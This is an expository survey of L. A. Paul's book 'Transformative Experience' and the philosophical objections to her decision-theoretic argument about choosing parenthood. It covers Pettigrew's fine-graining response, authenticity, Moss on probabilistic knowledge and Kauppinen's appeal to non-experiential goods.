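# L. A. Paul's Transformative Experience: the philosophers' objections and her replies

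## Paul's argument and what it assumes

*Transformative Experience* (2014) is a book by the philosopher L. A. Paul about choices that lead to a kind of life the chooser has never known. Her main example is the choice to have a first child. People usually try to imagine what being a parent would be like for them, compare that with life without children, and choose whichever seems better. Paul argues that nobody can do this rationally, because a person without children cannot know what being a parent would be like for her, and because parenthood may change what she wants from life. She sees the same problem in many other large decisions, such as emigrating, joining the military or, for someone born deaf, getting a cochlear implant.

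### Two kinds of transformation

An *epistemically transformative* experience teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned without having the experience. Paul's simplest case is the taste of durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. In her November 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, she relays a comparison with eating vanilla ice cream next to a sewer. Someone who has heard this comparison still does not know how durian tastes or whether she would like it. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes the same point with Vegemite, an Australian spread, an example she takes from the philosopher David Lewis.

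Both cases are based on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used Mary to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul stays out of that dispute and adds a step of her own. Since Mary does not know what red looks like, she also does not know whether she will feel joy or fear when she sees it, or how strongly. So she cannot know beforehand how good or bad seeing red will be for her. Several critics reject this step from a claim about knowledge to a claim about value.

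A *personally transformative* experience changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. An experience can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative. Tasting Vegemite for the first time, for example, doesn't change most people's priorities. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) uses "transformative experience" only for cases in which both changes occur and the new knowledge leads to the change in the person.

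In Paul's model case, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, they would never go back, and they tell you that a human cannot understand why. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, which removes the obvious moral objection. You cannot compare your present life with a vampire's, because you do not know what a vampire's life is like. It is also unclear how far to trust your friends, because, as Paul (2014) remarks in the book's opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, they now have the preferences of vampires.

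Paul thinks parenthood has the same structure. In the 2015 paper, she calls it epistemically transformative for largely physical reasons: pregnancy and birth, exhaustion, hormonal changes that also affect new fathers, and seeing and touching one's own newborn. Babysitting a niece does not provide these experiences. In the talk, Paul relies more on the parent's attachment to the child. Nobody can have that attachment before the child exists, and what it is like depends on which child one has. Attachment seems the better ground because it also covers adoptive parents, and Paul believes a version of her argument applies to them.

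Paul also holds that parenthood is personally transformative for most people. New parents may come to care less about their careers, and to care more about their child's welfare than their own. She allows that some people do not change in this way, but adds that nobody can find out in advance whether they will be one of them.

### Expected utility

Paul states her problem in terms of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The theory uses numbers to represent how much an agent values each outcome (her utilities) and how strongly she believes each proposition (her credences). To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that the act will lead to it, then adds up the results. The rational choice is the act with the highest expected utility.

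Suppose a hotel offers pineapple or toast for breakfast. You put the utility of ripe pineapple at 8, of unripe pineapple at 2 and of toast at 5, and you think there is a 75% chance the pineapple is ripe. The expected utility of ordering pineapple is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, which is higher than toast's 5, so you should order pineapple.

Paul accepts rough values in such sums, and her standard allows for ignorance and error, but the agent needs some defensible value for each outcome that matters. If durian replaces the toast, as it does in Paul's talk, and you have never tasted it, you have no number to set against the 6.5. At breakfast this hardly matters, because you can flip a coin or try the durian for fun. The stakes are much higher when you are deciding whether to have a first child, and Paul thinks people should care most about choosing rationally in such cases.

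### The argument step by step

Applied to parenthood, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a personal life choice, an agent compares her options by the *subjective value* of their outcomes. This is the value of living through an outcome, which depends on what it is like for her.
2. She works out these values by mental simulation: she imagines, from the inside, living through each outcome.
3. She can simulate an experience only if she has had that kind of experience before, or one that closely resembles it.
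4. For a person without children, becoming a parent is a new kind of experience.
5. So she cannot simulate it, and there is no value that she can rationally assign to it.
6. Without that value she cannot calculate the expected utility of having a child, and so cannot compare it with that of remaining childless.
7. So she cannot rationally choose either option on this basis.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol and one of Paul's main critics, calls this the utility ignorance objection.

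People do assign values to parenthood before they have children, and some of them turn out to be right. Paul answers that they were lucky. A prospective parent is like someone who must value a lottery ticket without knowing the prize. She may guess the correct figure, but she has no evidence for it.

Paul argues that even a single missing value can undermine the decision, although a person can assess other features of parenthood in advance, such as the chance to pass on her genes. What parenthood is like could, she says, turn out so good or so bad that it would "swamp" everything else. In the breakfast example, learning that durian costs less than pineapple does not help if the utility of durian's taste could be anything from −50 to 50.

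Paul considers whether decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance would work instead. The maximin rule, for example, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A person can use it without knowing how probable the outcomes are, but she has to know how bad the worst ones are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes the same point about any decision procedure.

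Paul does not conclude that it is irrational to have children or to remain childless. Her argument does not apply to a couple who have a child because they need an heir. She does accept some uncomfortable consequences. By her standard, the grief of a person who cannot have children is "not rational" if it rests on the expectation that parenthood would have been the best life for her, though Paul adds that such grief is neither wrong nor blameworthy.

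In the 2015 paper, Paul grants that you could use decision theory if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, although she doubts that you would know what parenthood is like. She dismisses the case as science fiction. Still, it implies that a person could know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, and much of the later criticism of Paul amounts to proposing more ordinary substitutes for the duplicate.

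### Whose preferences should decide?

Personal transformation creates a separate problem, which would remain even with perfect information about values. In her talk Paul describes someone who loves her life without children and has no wish to change it. Suppose all the research indicates, and all her friends agree, that she would be delighted with parenthood once she became a parent. To use invented numbers, she now rates her present life at 8 and parenthood at 3, but as a parent she would rate parenthood at 9 and her old life at 4. Her current ratings clearly favor remaining childless, while the ratings she would give as a parent clearly favor having a child.

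The definition of expected utility doesn't settle which pair she should use. If she uses her present numbers, she ignores the person who will live with the result, but using the later ones means overruling everything she now cares about, which Paul sees as a kind of self-alienation. A 2021 post on Oxford University Press's blog raises the same question about someone considering adoption. It adds that the person might compromise between the two sets of values, but doesn't explain how. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul describes the difficulty as the question of which "you" matters for the choice.

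The two problems make each other worse. A person who does not know what an experience is like may also be unable to tell how it will change her preferences. Paul therefore calls the situation "doubly serious." But solving one problem need not solve the other, and much of the literature deals with only one.

### What critics attack

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) traces Paul's challenge to three assumptions about what decision theory is for, how important subjective value is, and how an agent has to find that value.

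Paul works with a *deliberative conception* of decision theory, on which agents can consult their credences and utilities to reach or justify a choice. She also treats utilities as psychologically real, something like the strength of a person's preferences. Many economists instead start from an agent's preferences, check that these satisfy certain consistency axioms, and derive utilities from them. On that approach, a couple who prefer having a child already have all the utilities they need. Other theorists use decision theory only to evaluate choices. Villiger imagines someone who starts trying for a child because it rains on her birthday. On this view, if having a child does maximise her expected utility, her choice is rational, however silly her reason. Paul acknowledges that sophisticated decision theorists often take this evaluative view, but she is asking how a person should think when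 she has to decide, and the deliberative conception is at least a natural one for that question. In an early review of the book, also titled *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) objects that the conception is unrealistic because it depicts people as consciously reasoning with credences and values.

Subjective value, which is central to Paul's argument, covers more than pleasure and pain. It includes the whole character of a lived experience, including what it is like to have the beliefs, emotions and desires that come with it. Bykvist finds the concept ambiguous because Paul ties it both to how an experience feels and to how much the agent cares about it. If caring is what counts, a person may need to know only that she will like being a parent, without knowing what being a parent is like.

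Paul sets moral and other objective values aside and limits her argument to what she calls the predominant cultural paradigm. She holds that people in affluent Western societies are supposed to approach a decision like parenthood as a personal matter, with their own expected happiness and self-realisation at stake. She contrasts this with times when people had little choice about having children, or wanted them to help on the farm. The restriction protects the argument from some obvious counterexamples. For instance, Paul agrees that a person who refuses to become a vampire because she thinks it immoral may be choosing rationally. It also means that how widely the argument applies depends on how many people decide in the way she describes. Her evidence on this point is fairly thin. It includes guides for prospective parents and a minute's search of the web, which are better evidence of the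 advice people get than of how they choose.

The remaining assumption is that an agent has to find subjective values by first-personal simulation. Paul thinks that people should weigh scientific evidence and the advice of friends from their own point of view, but that without the relevant experience they lack the understanding to do so. This view rests on an ideal of *authenticity*, by which she means choosing from one's own first-personal understanding of the options and of the self one may become. As Villiger reads Paul, even an agent who miraculously knew the right value without simulating the outcome would not choose authentically. So even a critic who shows that surveys of parents can supply the missing value may still face the objection that nobody should settle such a question by survey.

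Paul proposes that you choose based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become in it. She calls the value of such a discovery, whether the experience turns out good or bad, *revelatory value*. Critics doubt that this value is important enough to base the choice on.

### Predecessors and replies

Paul drew on several earlier lines of work. She took the idea that some knowledge comes only with experience from Jackson and from Lewis's essay "What Experience Teaches". Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 paper on large personal decisions, *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes from a shelf is a small decision, and the Oxford University Press post explains that deliberating over it would be pointless. Big decisions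 transform the person who makes them, and Ullmann-Margalit thought that they too fall outside the ordinary theory. She had already outlined this view in *Opting*, an abstract from 1984/85. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) addressed the problem of changing preferences through the case of someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not. Villiger credits Paul with connecting the epistemic and personal kinds of change and arguing that together they create a distinctive puzzle about choice.

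Paul's paper on parenthood was available online before it appeared in print, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) lists press discussions from as early as 2013. *Res Philosophica* published the paper in a special issue in April 2015, with responses from Elizabeth Harman, Ruth Chang, Antti Kauppinen and others. Paul answered them over some seventy pages in *Transformative Choice* (2015). That year she also replied to Pettigrew, Elizabeth Barnes and John Campbell in a symposium in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Early reviewers of *Transformative Experience* included Bykvist, Irena Cronin in *Dialogue* and Pettigrew in *Mind*, and Paul's website also lists reviews by Amia Srinivasan, William Talbott and Cass Sunstein. In 2019 the *Rivista internazionale di Filosofia e Psicologia* published another symposium, with papers by Paul Bloom, Jenann Ismael,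 Bykvist, and John McCoy and Tomer Ullman. Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) in 2022.

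## Whether you can estimate the value of an experience you have never had

Paul's argument requires that a person without children has no rational way to put a value on parenthood. Some critics reply that such a person can know or imagine enough of what parenthood is like to put a value on it. Others grant that she cannot know what it is like, but think she can still find out how good it would probably be for her.

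### Similar experiences and imagination

Many people have experiences close to parenthood before they have children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Elizabeth Harman holds that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin starts with features of parenthood that anyone can describe from outside, such as having little money and little sleep, both of which are familiar to graduate students. If what parenthood is like depends on such conditions, a person who has lived through enough of them can form some idea of it.

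Paul replied to Harman that a person with close enough experience is not facing a transformative choice. If raising your brother taught you what being a parent is like, the transformation happened then, and having your own child will not be epistemically transformative. This reply protects Paul's claim by narrowing it, since becoming a parent is then transformative for only some people. It also treats earlier experience as either sufficient or useless, but most prospective parents have experience that falls somewhere in between. *Expecting the Unexpected* describes a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He does not know what having his own child would be like, but he has grounds for thinking he would enjoy it. Calculating expected utility requires only an estimate of how good the experience would be, which partial knowledge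 can support.

Amy Kind thinks we can work out much of the rest through imagination. You can imagine babysitting for the first time and, if your imagination is good enough, scale up gradually from there to parenthood. Arpaly attributes our ignorance to details that don't occur to us. For example, most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but they could work this out without being giraffes. These proposals are least convincing for a new sense, because a person blind from birth has no visual experience to scale up from.

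In *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, Ismael (2019) urged Paul to give imagination and uncertainty a larger place in a meaningful life. Paul agreed that people can train their imaginations, but denied that observing an experience through art amounts to having it. If you told a veteran that you knew what fighting in Vietnam was like because you had seen a graphic film about it, she argues, the veteran would rightly object. But someone deciding whether to enlist needs to know how bad combat is, and she may learn a good deal about that from the film. Paul herself recommends giving more credence to people whose experiences we cannot imagine, which is close to what her critics propose.

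Villiger cites a meta-analysis of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings. Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If simulation failed specifically for transformative experiences, we would expect larger errors there. But people might be equally bad at both, and Paul's subjective value includes more than how happy or unhappy someone feels. People in the studies may also have relied on something other than simulation, such as what they had heard from others.

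### The Mystery Closet

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a person can learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like. Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a funfair attraction. Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room, reads that customers who enter it have an extremely rare experience. Thousands have done so, every one greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value the experience, and it would be rational for her to go in.

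Behaviour can be evidence too. Anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Mary can also use conflicting reports. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should give each outcome a credence of 0.5. Whether she should eat it depends on her attitude to risk.

In correspondence with the three philosophers, Paul agreed that Mary could rationally rely on testimony in both cases. She still worried that people differ widely in how they value the outcomes of many transformative experiences. These differences make the testimony less informative, but decision theory can represent them.

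### The fine-graining response

In his paper for the 2015 symposium, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew showed how to represent uncertainty about the value of an experience you have never had. Decision theorists represent uncertainty with a list of possible states of the world, which usually concern things outside the agent, such as whether it will rain. Pettigrew adds facts about the agent's own utilities, such as how much someone deciding whether to adopt a child would value being a parent. This is why he later called his approach the *fine-graining response*.

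1. She lists her acts (adopt or don't adopt) and the possible states of the world. She finds that she does not know the utility of adopting.
2. She lists the utility functions she might have, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each assigns a number to every outcome.
3. She divides each original state S into finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is uᵢ".
4. In each finer state, she gives an act A the utility that uᵢ gives it: u(A & S & my utility function is uᵢ) = uᵢ(A & S). If the state specifies that she values parenthood at 10, the utility of becoming a parent in that state is 10.
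5. She uses her evidence to assign credences to the finer states, and calculates expected utility in the usual way.

She can now treat the missing utility as an ordinary unknown fact. She doesn't need to know what the possible experiences feel like, because the list contains only numbers.

Pettigrew imagines a woman deciding whether to adopt a child and a survey of a large random sample from a population to which she belongs. 70% of respondents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. Without other evidence, she can reasonably use those figures as her credences. With invented utilities of 10 for high, −5 for low and 4 for remaining childless, the expected utility of adopting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. This is more than 4, so she should adopt. With these utilities, adopting is the better choice whenever her credence in the good result is above 60%.

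The result depends heavily on how bad the bad cases are. In a later paper, *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Again 70% of parents value it positively, but the expected utility is now 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. So the prospective parent needs to know how strongly parents feel, not just how many are satisfied, and she needs this on the same scale she uses to value her own life without children. Surveys rarely provide this information, which is a serious practical difficulty but does not show that an estimate is impossible in principle.

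### Sally and the authenticity reply

Paul allows that an agent can divide up the states and form credences about them, but she objects to the kind of evidence the agent has to use. In the 2015 parenthood paper she describes Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one simply because she knows remaining childless will maximise her utility. Anne has always expected parenthood to make her miserable, but has a child because she knows it will maximise hers. Paul finds both ways of deciding "bizarre". In the book she adds that people who leave their own perspective out of such a choice no longer own it, and face a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". She compares them to someone who obeys a moral code or a group's views without sharing its values.

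Pettigrew rejects the comparison. A person who defers to her group uses the group's utilities in the calculation, whereas a person who consults a survey uses it to predict her own. If she learned that the parents in the survey had drastically different values from hers in every other part of life, she would give up the 70% figure, because she could no longer learn much about herself from it. Someone who only wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to give it up.

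Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa say much the same about Anne, who has changed her mind after receiving evidence about what would satisfy her own preferences. They think Paul conflates two senses of "first-personal" deliberation: imagining an experience from the inside, and aiming to satisfy one's own desires. They see a plausible link between authenticity and the second sense, which is compatible with using testimony.

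According to Villiger, John Campbell, another contributor to the symposium, objected that Paul's account of authenticity relied too much on knowing what an experience is like and neglected external or impersonal factors. Khan (2021) objects that Paul's accounts of rational preference and authentic preference both presuppose imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes. This is a problem for the Sally case because Sally has never been a parent, so her original wish for a child is not based on acquaintance either. By Paul's standard the wish was never authentic, and it is hard to see how Sally betrays herself by giving it up.

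Bykvist suggested that a person may need to know only that she will like being a parent. Paul replied in 2019 that, given human psychology, people cannot know the value of a transformative experience without first knowing what it feels like. Reading picture books to a toddler, for example, has a special quality when the child is your own. Yet earlier in the same reply she said that expert advice "solves the value gap problem", because it gives us information about values that we cannot get for ourselves. The two remarks are consistent only if a person can learn how valuable an experience will be without understanding why.

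Paul seems to have this in mind. You can tell a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, but he will not know what seeing green is like. Gaining sight may also make him worse at finding his way around and change his relationships with his family. Paul thinks he needs to understand the new life to see why these drawbacks are worth accepting. So in 2019 she described authenticity as choosing "knowledgably, with understanding".

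This ideal is more attractive than a general suspicion of statistics, but it weakens the original argument, because a person can lack the understanding it calls for and still have a well-supported expected utility. Villiger notes that Paul came to accept that testimony can sometimes lead to a rational choice, though one that sacrifices authenticity. Her critics were right on this point. Her remaining claim is about how people should want to make such choices, and a person who mainly wants her life to go well may not share Paul's preference.

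Paul has a better objection to relying on reports from people the experience has changed. She points out that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content afterwards, but that this is no reason to have one. Customers of the Mystery Closet, by contrast, presumably leave with their tastes unchanged. If parents enjoy parenthood because it has altered what they want, their reports don't settle whether to choose by the preferences people have before becoming parents or the ones they have afterwards. Pettigrew's aggregate utility solution is meant to address this separate problem.

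### Reflective replacement and sharks

In her replies to the 2015 symposium, Paul introduced an exception, *reflective replacement*, to her requirement of mental simulation. When scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad a transformative outcome will be for you, you may rationally and authentically replace your own assessment with theirs. Villiger explains that someone who has never taken heroin can refuse it on this basis if the evidence clearly shows that its long-term subjective value will be negative.

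The exception is sensible, but if very accurate evidence can make a choice authentic without simulation, Paul has to give up the principle that authenticity requires simulation. The disagreement is then about how accurate the evidence has to be. A 70/30 survey presumably falls short, but Paul needs to explain why authenticity should begin at some higher figure.

Paul faces a similar difficulty with experiences that are obviously terrible. She accepts that nobody needs to simulate being eaten alive by sharks, because it is bad whatever it is like. Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera ask where such cases begin. They describe a long series of unfamiliar months, each with one more second of intense pain than the one before, from a single second in the first month to almost the whole of the last. If Paul is right, one extra second of pain somewhere in the series takes a person from having no idea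 how a month compares with her present life to knowing that it is worse. Calling the boundary vague does not help much, because Paul would still need some rule for the months in the vague region. Campbell and Mosquera conclude that we should give up the requirement of prior experience rather than deny that we know shark attacks are bad.

A later paper, *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024), offers another solution, which restricts the problem to decisions that could satisfy some of a person's new core preferences while frustrating others. This would explain why parenthood is puzzling and a shark attack is not. The paper also holds that people can partly imagine beforehand what traumatic experiences are like. If so, Paul would have to explain why they cannot do the same for parenthood, which shares far more with ordinary life.

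### Moss on probabilistic knowledge

Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion without relying on authenticity. In her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), she argues that credences, like full beliefs, can count as knowledge. Suppose two people are 60% confident that a coin will land heads. One knows the coin's bias, while the other trusts an expert who, this time, made the number up. Both credences are justified and correct, but only the first person knows that heads is 60% likely.

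Moss thinks a credence gives you a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. Statistics often do not give a person knowledge of her own chances, because she belongs to many groups, or *reference classes*, with different statistics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%. A survey of all parents raises the same problem for a prospective adoptive parent, since the figures may differ for adoptive parents, for men or for people with little family support. When the stakes are high, Moss requires a person to rule out the possibility that her own chance differs from the general figure. When she is choosing a spread for her toast, that possibility is not relevant, and the general figure is enough.

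Pettigrew first objects that this is no longer Paul's problem. A doctor might have a treatment that cured 98% of patients in a trial and made the other 2% severely worse. Her patient may belong to a group with different results, so her credences do not count as knowledge by Moss's standard. Yet the case involves no transformative experience, and the doctor is choosing for somebody else.

He also thinks that Moss misdescribes what is wrong with a credence copied directly from a survey. If you know that other reference classes matter and you ignore them, your credence is not even justified. But you can take them into account without ruling them out. Suppose the prospective parent is a moderately anxious person, and thinks it equally likely that the share of anxious parents who value parenthood highly is 70% or 50%. Her credence should then be 60%. Despite the new uncertainty, she can still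 calculate the expected utility of adopting. With the earlier utilities, it falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, the same as the value of remaining childless.

Moss could reply that this credence is justified but still not knowledge, since there may be relevant groups the woman has never considered. Pettigrew thinks this sets the standard too high. By that standard, few people in a high-stakes situation would know that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50% likely, because few people know all the causes involved. His objection seems right, but his solution depends on the woman having justified credences about anxious parents. If she has no evidence about them, she may be unable to defend a credence of 60% over one of 50% or 70%, and these credences lead to different choices.

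### Is it only ordinary uncertainty?

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept that evidence about parenthood is often too thin or too messy to support precise credences. They compare this to Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody knows quite how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though toothpaste is familiar. They conclude that poor evidence is why precise credences about parenthood are hard to form, and that the newness of the experience doesn't add to the difficulty.

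They also point out that Paul's original argument would apply to minor choices. Accepting a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so if a single unknown value prevents a person from calculating expected utility, she cannot use decision theory to decide about the date either. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices, but the calculation for the date still includes the unknown value.

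Isaacs (2020) and Khan deny that transformative experiences threaten standard decision theory. According to Villiger, they argue that the theory starts from an agent's current preferences, so she doesn't need to find out her utilities first. Isaacs holds that transformative decisions just involve a lot of uncertainty. Their reply is less helpful to someone who is still trying to form a preference.

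John Collins argues in *Neophobia* (2015) that Paul's argument works only if facts about a person's utilities go beyond facts about her preferences. Otherwise, she could know that she prefers having a child even if she cannot simulate it. Paul answered that such a person has no real preference either, because she cannot represent the outcome well enough to have the necessary beliefs and desires about it. But this reply is hard to reconcile with what Paul says about the Mystery Closet. Mary can represent that outcome as the experience every customer valued, and Paul agrees that she can rationally choose it.

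Collins also argues that neophobia, an aversion to unfamiliar things, can be rational. The adoption calculation has no obvious place for it, since an unfamiliar option worth 5.5 beats a familiar one worth 4 however the agent feels about unfamiliarity. She could subtract something from the utility of adopting to reflect her aversion, but *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* raises a difficulty for such adjustments. It argues that risk is itself part of some transformative experiences and can affect their value. Decision theorists commonly measure how much a person values an outcome by the gambles she would accept to get it, and this method becomes unreliable if she also cares about the gambling.

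## Whether what it is like should settle the choice

A person who cannot find out what parenthood would be like may still know a lot about how a child would affect her marriage, work and income. If she can decide on those grounds, her ignorance matters little. So Paul also has to show that subjective value matters too much to leave out of the decision. Villiger names Chang, Khan, and Reuter and Messerli (2018) among the philosophers who think other values alone can often settle such choices.

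### The texture fetishist

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, call someone a "texture fetishist" if he values an outcome mainly for the texture of experiencing it. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, gives the example of a man who learns from a crystal ball exactly how happy and wealthy he will be if he becomes a parent, how pleasant he will find it, what it will do to his career and how happy the child will be. Most people would then be ready to decide, but a texture fetishist would not, because he still doesn't know the exact quality of the experience, and he cares about that quality whether or not he would enjoy it. Bykvist thinks that such people are rare and that rationality doesn't require anyone to become one.

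The crystal ball example separates not knowing whether you would be happy as a parent from not knowing exactly what parenthood would feel like. The first is a serious obstacle to deciding, though evidence can reduce the uncertainty. You may have no way to learn the second in advance, but it is hard to see why that should prevent a decision once you know everything else. The example doesn't show that the decision is easy for real prospective parents, who have no crystal ball.

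Bykvist uses the example in a dilemma based on an ambiguity he sees in "subjective value". On one reading, an experience's value depends on how much a person cares about it, so she only has to predict whether she will like it and how much. On the other, some features of an experience make it valuable whatever she thinks of it. Paul sometimes writes as if intensity were such a feature. Bykvist replies that even wine connoisseurs don't believe this, since the best wine is not the one with the most acidity, sweetness and tannin. If Paul answers that the value depends on the right combination of features, a prospective parent can ask people who know the experience, just as a wine buyer relies on connoisseurs who know his taste. So on either reading, a person can form credences about an experience's value without having had it.

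Paul replied that she means the value of living one kind of life rather than another, which is more than the value of a feeling. A woman who has to give up part of a career she loves to have a child naturally wants to know what each life would be like, so that she understands what she is losing. Paul says that if this is texture fetishism, it is shared by everyone who refuses "to ignore human feelings and human sensibility". This is a good defence of the wish to know, but it is less effective against the crystal ball, which does provide information about feelings, including how happy everyone will be. Paul would have to show that a person with all that information still could not choose rationally.

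Kauppinen (2015), in *What's So Great About Experience?*, also thinks a person needs to know much less than Paul requires. He argues that experiences, considered simply as experiences, are good for us only insofar as they are pleasant or contribute to our happiness in some other way, such as through a calm mood. Suppose you follow a performance of *Macbeth* attentively but don't enjoy it or get anything further from it. Kauppinen thinks this rich, complex experience was not good for you. He treats novelty the same way. Mary may be delighted when she first sees red, but showing her a slightly different shade every day from then on would not give her a good life.

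Parenthood is a difficult case for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes the novelist Zadie Smith, who writes that her child gives her little pleasure but a good deal of joy, a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight". Kauppinen can say that such joy is part of happiness, since he doesn't limit happiness to pleasure. But the broader his notion of happiness, the harder it is for a person without children to predict how happy she would be as a parent.

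### Goods that do not depend on experience

Kauppinen mainly argues that experience is usually not the most important thing at stake. He starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give you a perfect illusion of being, say, a rock star with a Nobel Prize. Most people think actually leading such a life would be better for them, even though it would feel the same. If they are right, some things are good for a person apart from how she experiences them. Kauppinen's candidates include achievement, friendship and meaning in life.

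A person can often recognise these goods in advance. When the painter Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he could not know what life there would be like. But he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one, and he may have had some idea which choice made that more likely. Kauppinen recommends making life choices on what he calls a *story-regarding* basis, asking which option successfully continues the projects and commitments a person already has. A couple may have a child because they see it as the next stage of their relationship, and someone else may remain childless because she has dedicated herself to a cause.

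Kauppinen adds that our ignorance of future experience usually matters less than we think. He relies on research by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who found that people overestimate how much events will affect their feelings. After a broken relationship, a failed bid for tenure or even the loss of a limb, people tend to return to roughly their usual state sooner than they expect. There are exceptions, such as caring for a severely disabled child without support, but Kauppinen says we can tell in advance that these are hard. Where we can't predict the effect, he expects average happiness to be about the same whichever option we choose.

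That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If half of all parents became much happier and half much less happy, the average would not change, but each person would have a lot at stake. Kauppinen also admits that his claim that achievement and friendship matter more is hard to prove, because such goods may not be measurable on the same scale as pleasure. He points out that people often choose integrity or commitment over happiness. This shows that they care about more than experience, but it doesn't show that experience rarely decides what they choose.

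Paul accepts that moral and other objective values should influence who we become, but she replies that in many hard personal choices they "do not decide the matter". For example, no moral rule determines whether a man blind from birth should gain sight, so he has to weigh watching films and sunsets with his family against the skills he would lose.

Paul also notes that such choices are hard partly because society doesn't accommodate the people who face them. Elizabeth Barnes's work on social identity adds a reason to distrust public descriptions of an unfamiliar life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, she observes that disabled people can easily find the role of "brave inspiration" but not that of a person thriving in an unconventional body. Someone who relies on public descriptions to judge a future with a disability may therefore badly misjudge it.

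So Kauppinen and Paul may be describing different people. A person whose commitments clearly favour one option can follow them, but someone whose commitments conflict, or who has none that bear on the question, still has reason to wonder what each life would be like. Bykvist warns that this limits the scope of Paul's argument, since most life-changing decisions involve important moral or practical values. But the argument still covers many of the people who find the decision agonising.

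### Can an unknown value swamp the others?

Paul also claims, more ambitiously, that the unknown value of an experience could always outweigh the known considerations. Villiger (2023) defends this claim in *Rational transformative decision-making* against philosophers who think subjective values are often irrelevant to how options rank.

The unknown value of an experience can swamp other values only if it can vary widely enough. Chang (2015) points out in *Transformative Choices* that a person can know that having a child is not as bad as being boiled in oil. Kauppinen says that eating durian can't be as horrible as having a tooth pulled or as enjoyable as winning a Nobel Prize. When the unknown value is limited in this way, other values can still settle the choice.

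In an example with invented figures, Kauppinen supposes that the experience of being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100, and a childless life anything from 20 to 60. At worst, parenthood comes out 160 points behind (−100 against 60), and at best 80 points ahead (100 against 20). If all the other values together favour having a child by more than 160, having a child is the better option whatever the experience is like. If they favour remaining childless by more than 80, remaining childless is better. If their advantage to either side is smaller than that, the result is open. Paul is therefore right that a modest known advantage may not be enough, but "always" is too strong unless the unknown value has no limits.

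Expected utility theory, however, weights each good or bad result by its probability, so an option can be rational to choose without being better whatever happens. If a prospective parent has even rough evidence that −100 is very unlikely, that possibility counts for correspondingly little. Swamping is a serious threat only if she can't form any reasonable credences about the extremes, and Paul's critics have good arguments that she often can. The swamping argument therefore depends on Paul's earlier claim about ignorance and doesn't independently support it.

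According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Rachel McKinnon concludes that it can be rational to undergo gender transition. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Someone in this position may not know what life after transition will be like, but she knows from experience that her present life is terrible. The argument therefore doesn't need objective values to outweigh subjective ones, though it does assume that transition is unlikely to be just as bad. Paul replies to arguments of this kind that such a person is not choosing on the basis of what the new life will be like, which is true but doesn't make her choice any less rational.

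Villiger offers a way to choose rationally even if swamping is possible. It applies to people who already want the transformative outcome.

1. The person looks back at earlier transformative outcomes that she wanted and got, and finds that their subjective value was generally positive.
2. She checks the testimony of others to see whether this also holds for the outcome she now wants.
3. If it does, she infers that the expected subjective value of the new outcome is positive, although she doesn't know how large it is.
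4. She may then choose this outcome if its non-subjective value alone is at least as high as the overall value of every other option.

Suppose the non-subjective value of having a child is 6, and a childless life is worth 5 in total. Any positive value the experience adds keeps the total above 5, so she can choose to have the child without knowing how much it adds. If the non-subjective value were 4, she could not use the rule to decide, because she would need to know whether the experience adds more than 1.

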